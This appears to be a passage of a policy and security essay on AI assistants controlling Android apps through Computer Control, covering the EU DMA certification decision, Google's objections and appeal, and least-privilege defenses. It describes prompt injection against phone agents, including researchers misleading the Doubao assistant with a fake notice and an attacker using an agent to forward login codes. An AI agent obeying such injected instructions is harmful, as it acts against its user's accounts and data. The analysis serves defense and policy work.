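A separate problem is who bears responsibility for mistakes. The user chooses the apps and decides whether to watch, while Google controls the model, its filters, the list of available apps and when Gemini hands control to the user. If the user bears the loss from every mistake, Google has less reason to spend money preventing them, although bad publicity gives it some. The help page shows that users have less protection against loss than the limits on the screen might suggest, although it does not settle who is legally liable.

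### Vetting as an alternative explanation

Perhaps users are safe because only a preloaded assistant, which the phone's maker has checked, can use Computer Control, and the list of apps adds little protection. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* supports part of this view. It says assistants already have safe access to Android's capabilities, "with phone makers playing a key role in vetting them".

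Vetting protects better than scoping against an assistant built to steal. Such an assistant would request access to as many apps as possible and invent a reason for each. Scoping would confine it to those apps, but it could still take everything in them.

Vetting the company behind an honest assistant does not stop the assistant from obeying someone else's hostile message. The maker of the Doubao phone chose its assistant and built it into the system, but Zou and colleagues could still mislead the assistant with a fake notice.

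If vetting also tested resistance to injection, it would make the agent less likely to obey injected instructions, while the scope limits what the agent can do when it does obey. A European Commission decision may soon show how much each contributes, because it will open Computer Control to companies that phone makers did not choose.

### The European decision of 16 July 2026

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a European Union law on the largest digital platforms, requires Google to give competitors the same access to Android's features as its own services have. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified what this means for AI assistants. The decision is legally binding, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), but courts can still review it.

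The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open, free of charge, and screen automation through Computer Control is one of them. For this and four other sensitive features, Google may require assistants to meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. The timetable is:

- **1 February 2027:** Google publishes draft terms for certification.
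- **1 May 2027:** Google publishes the final terms and begins to accept applications, each of which must receive an answer within four weeks.
- **1 August 2027:** the latest date for opening screen automation to rivals.

Google must not impose "unnecessarily cumbersome settings" or additional friction on people who choose a rival assistant. It could probably still add extra confirmations if Gemini's users face them too, since the DMA's standard is equal treatment. For example, a rule that every assistant must ask before writing to a new recipient would treat them all the same.

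Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, says that a certified assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and that its developer must keep up with new vulnerabilities. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if Google has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users. *Keeping the Gate* criticizes these conditions as too vague to check and too dependent on trust in the developer. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission rejected distrust of third parties as a reason for restricting them, because nobody outside Apple could verify it.

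That criticism of "adequately hardened" seems right as the phrase stands. Google could make it more precise by requiring a maximum attack success rate on a published set of attacks, but success rates change as attacks change, so the test would need regular updates.

### Google's objection and the Commission's answer

Kleidermacher and Liderman, two of Google's heads of Android security, responded to the decision in August in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026). They welcome certification but object that independent certifiers could approve an assistant without Google's oversight. They also object that users must be able to bypass certification and give any app screen automation, which scammers could talk them into doing. Their third objection is that continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen needs no certification.

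Google adds that a qualification process without strong enforcement by the platform is "mere security theater". It is criticizing weak vetting and does not object to limits on apps.

Twelve outside experts signed the post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, which might gain business from stricter certification. Some of the post's harshest comments are about the April draft, including one that calls the proposals dangerous for "every citizen of this world".

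The Commission answers that users must consent to each assistant's access, that Google may restrict the five sensitive features, and that European data protection and product security laws still apply. It also points out that the DMA allows Google to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system.

Google appears to overstate its case on independent certifiers. Wolters Kluwer reads the decision as letting Google approve every certifier and revoke any certification. Kleidermacher and Liderman instead want Google to have the final say on each assistant, which would let it decide which rivals may compete with it.

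The bypass is more worrying, although the Commission's public account does not mention it. Repeated consent requests are a weak defence against a caller who tells the victim what to press. But a scammer can already talk a victim into granting accessibility access, which exposes more of the phone than a Computer Control session does. The bypass would add risk mainly on phones where Advanced Protection Mode prevents this. If Google's list and the dialog for each app also applied to uncertified assistants, the scope would be the main protection left.

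Kleidermacher and Liderman are right that the Commission left access to live screen content off its list of sensitive features. An assistant that watches the user's own screen can read a banking app it has no permission to operate. The Commission requires the same consent as for Google's own services, which is fair to competitors but does not narrow the access.

They also justify Google's control over certification by citing its "direct accountability to protect users". That is hard to reconcile with a help page that makes users responsible for purchases they didn't intend.

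Google appealed on 29 September. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reports that the case is before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg and that the Commission has not accused Google of breaking these requirements. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). Google also argues that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

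Google has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out, so evidence from other sources would be useful. If several assistants use Computer Control from August 2027, researchers will be able to test them on the same apps, tasks and attacks. Large differences in harm would show that the choice of assistant matters a great deal even when their access is scoped.

### Assistants without access to Computer Control

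Until then, rivals mostly have to rely on accessibility services. Developers outside the EU may have to wait longer because the Commission's deadline doesn't apply to them.

Some companies may avoid accessibility services by asking for ordinary Android permissions. In *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android*, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) found text in an unreleased version of ChatGPT for requests to look up contacts, place calls, read and send text messages, view the screen, and access notifications to control music. OpenAI may never release these features, and the text doesn't describe tapping inside other apps.

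Each of these permissions covers a function, such as placing a call, and is much narrower than an accessibility service, but they are still powerful in combination. Text messages often contain login codes, and if an assistant can both read and send texts, an attacker could use it to forward those codes. An agent with these permissions but no access to shopping apps could do more damage than one that can operate five shopping apps.

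Vetting and scoping can work against each other. If Google reserves the scoped route for assistants it trusts, some users of other assistants will grant accessibility access instead, unless they have turned on Advanced Protection Mode. With the invented losses, one user who grants accessibility access loses as much per task as 83 users with a grocery grant. A certification process that small developers can't afford could therefore increase total harm, even if every assistant that passed it were excellent.

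Google could reduce this problem by offering a low-risk tier. An assistant that operates only food and ride apps might face a simple check, while one that operates messaging apps would have to pass demanding tests. The Commission's conditions seem to allow this if Google applies the same tiers to everyone.

### Official advice on limiting the damage

The case for scoping rests on least privilege, an old rule of computer security that each program should get only the access it needs for its job. The rule is meant for systems where some programs will fail or be taken over by an attacker. It can be applied without knowing in advance how that will happen, so it is well suited to a weakness that nobody can fully remove.

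David C applies similar reasoning to language models and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. A programmer can fix the flaw in an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model will always be open to some deception. Developers should therefore treat injection as a residual risk and reduce its likelihood and impact. Training a model to resist injection or marking outside text as untrusted makes attacks harder. Filters for known phrases are less dependable because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

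In its post, the NCSC puts more weight on safeguards that don't depend on a language model. It advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. On a phone, this would mean asking, before approving an app, what a thief could do if they held the phone with that app open. The potential damage is tolerable for a coffee app but usually not for a mail account.

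David C recommends safeguards that ordinary program code enforces. Android's block on opening other apps is one, but a handover that relies on the model's judgement is not. The advice supports scoping, but it also implies that a list of apps is too coarse. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's message could not write to the user's contacts, because the stranger can't. Computer Control has no such rule, so an agent in a messenger keeps all its privileges no matter who wrote the text on the screen.

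Limits on apps can also help detect attacks. David C advises developers to log failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually need several tries before they succeed. If an agent that is supposed to be reading a calendar tries to open the phone's settings, the refusal prevents the harm and suggests that something in the calendar is hostile. Android could then pause the task. Under full accessibility control, the same step would look like ordinary use of the phone.

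The NCSC post also suggests that language models may be the wrong tool for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Google similarly tells people not to use screen automation for emergencies or for tasks involving sensitive information. A crypto wallet is an obvious candidate for exclusion. Users could exclude such an app by never approving it, but people approve requests so readily that it would be safer for Google to keep it off the list.
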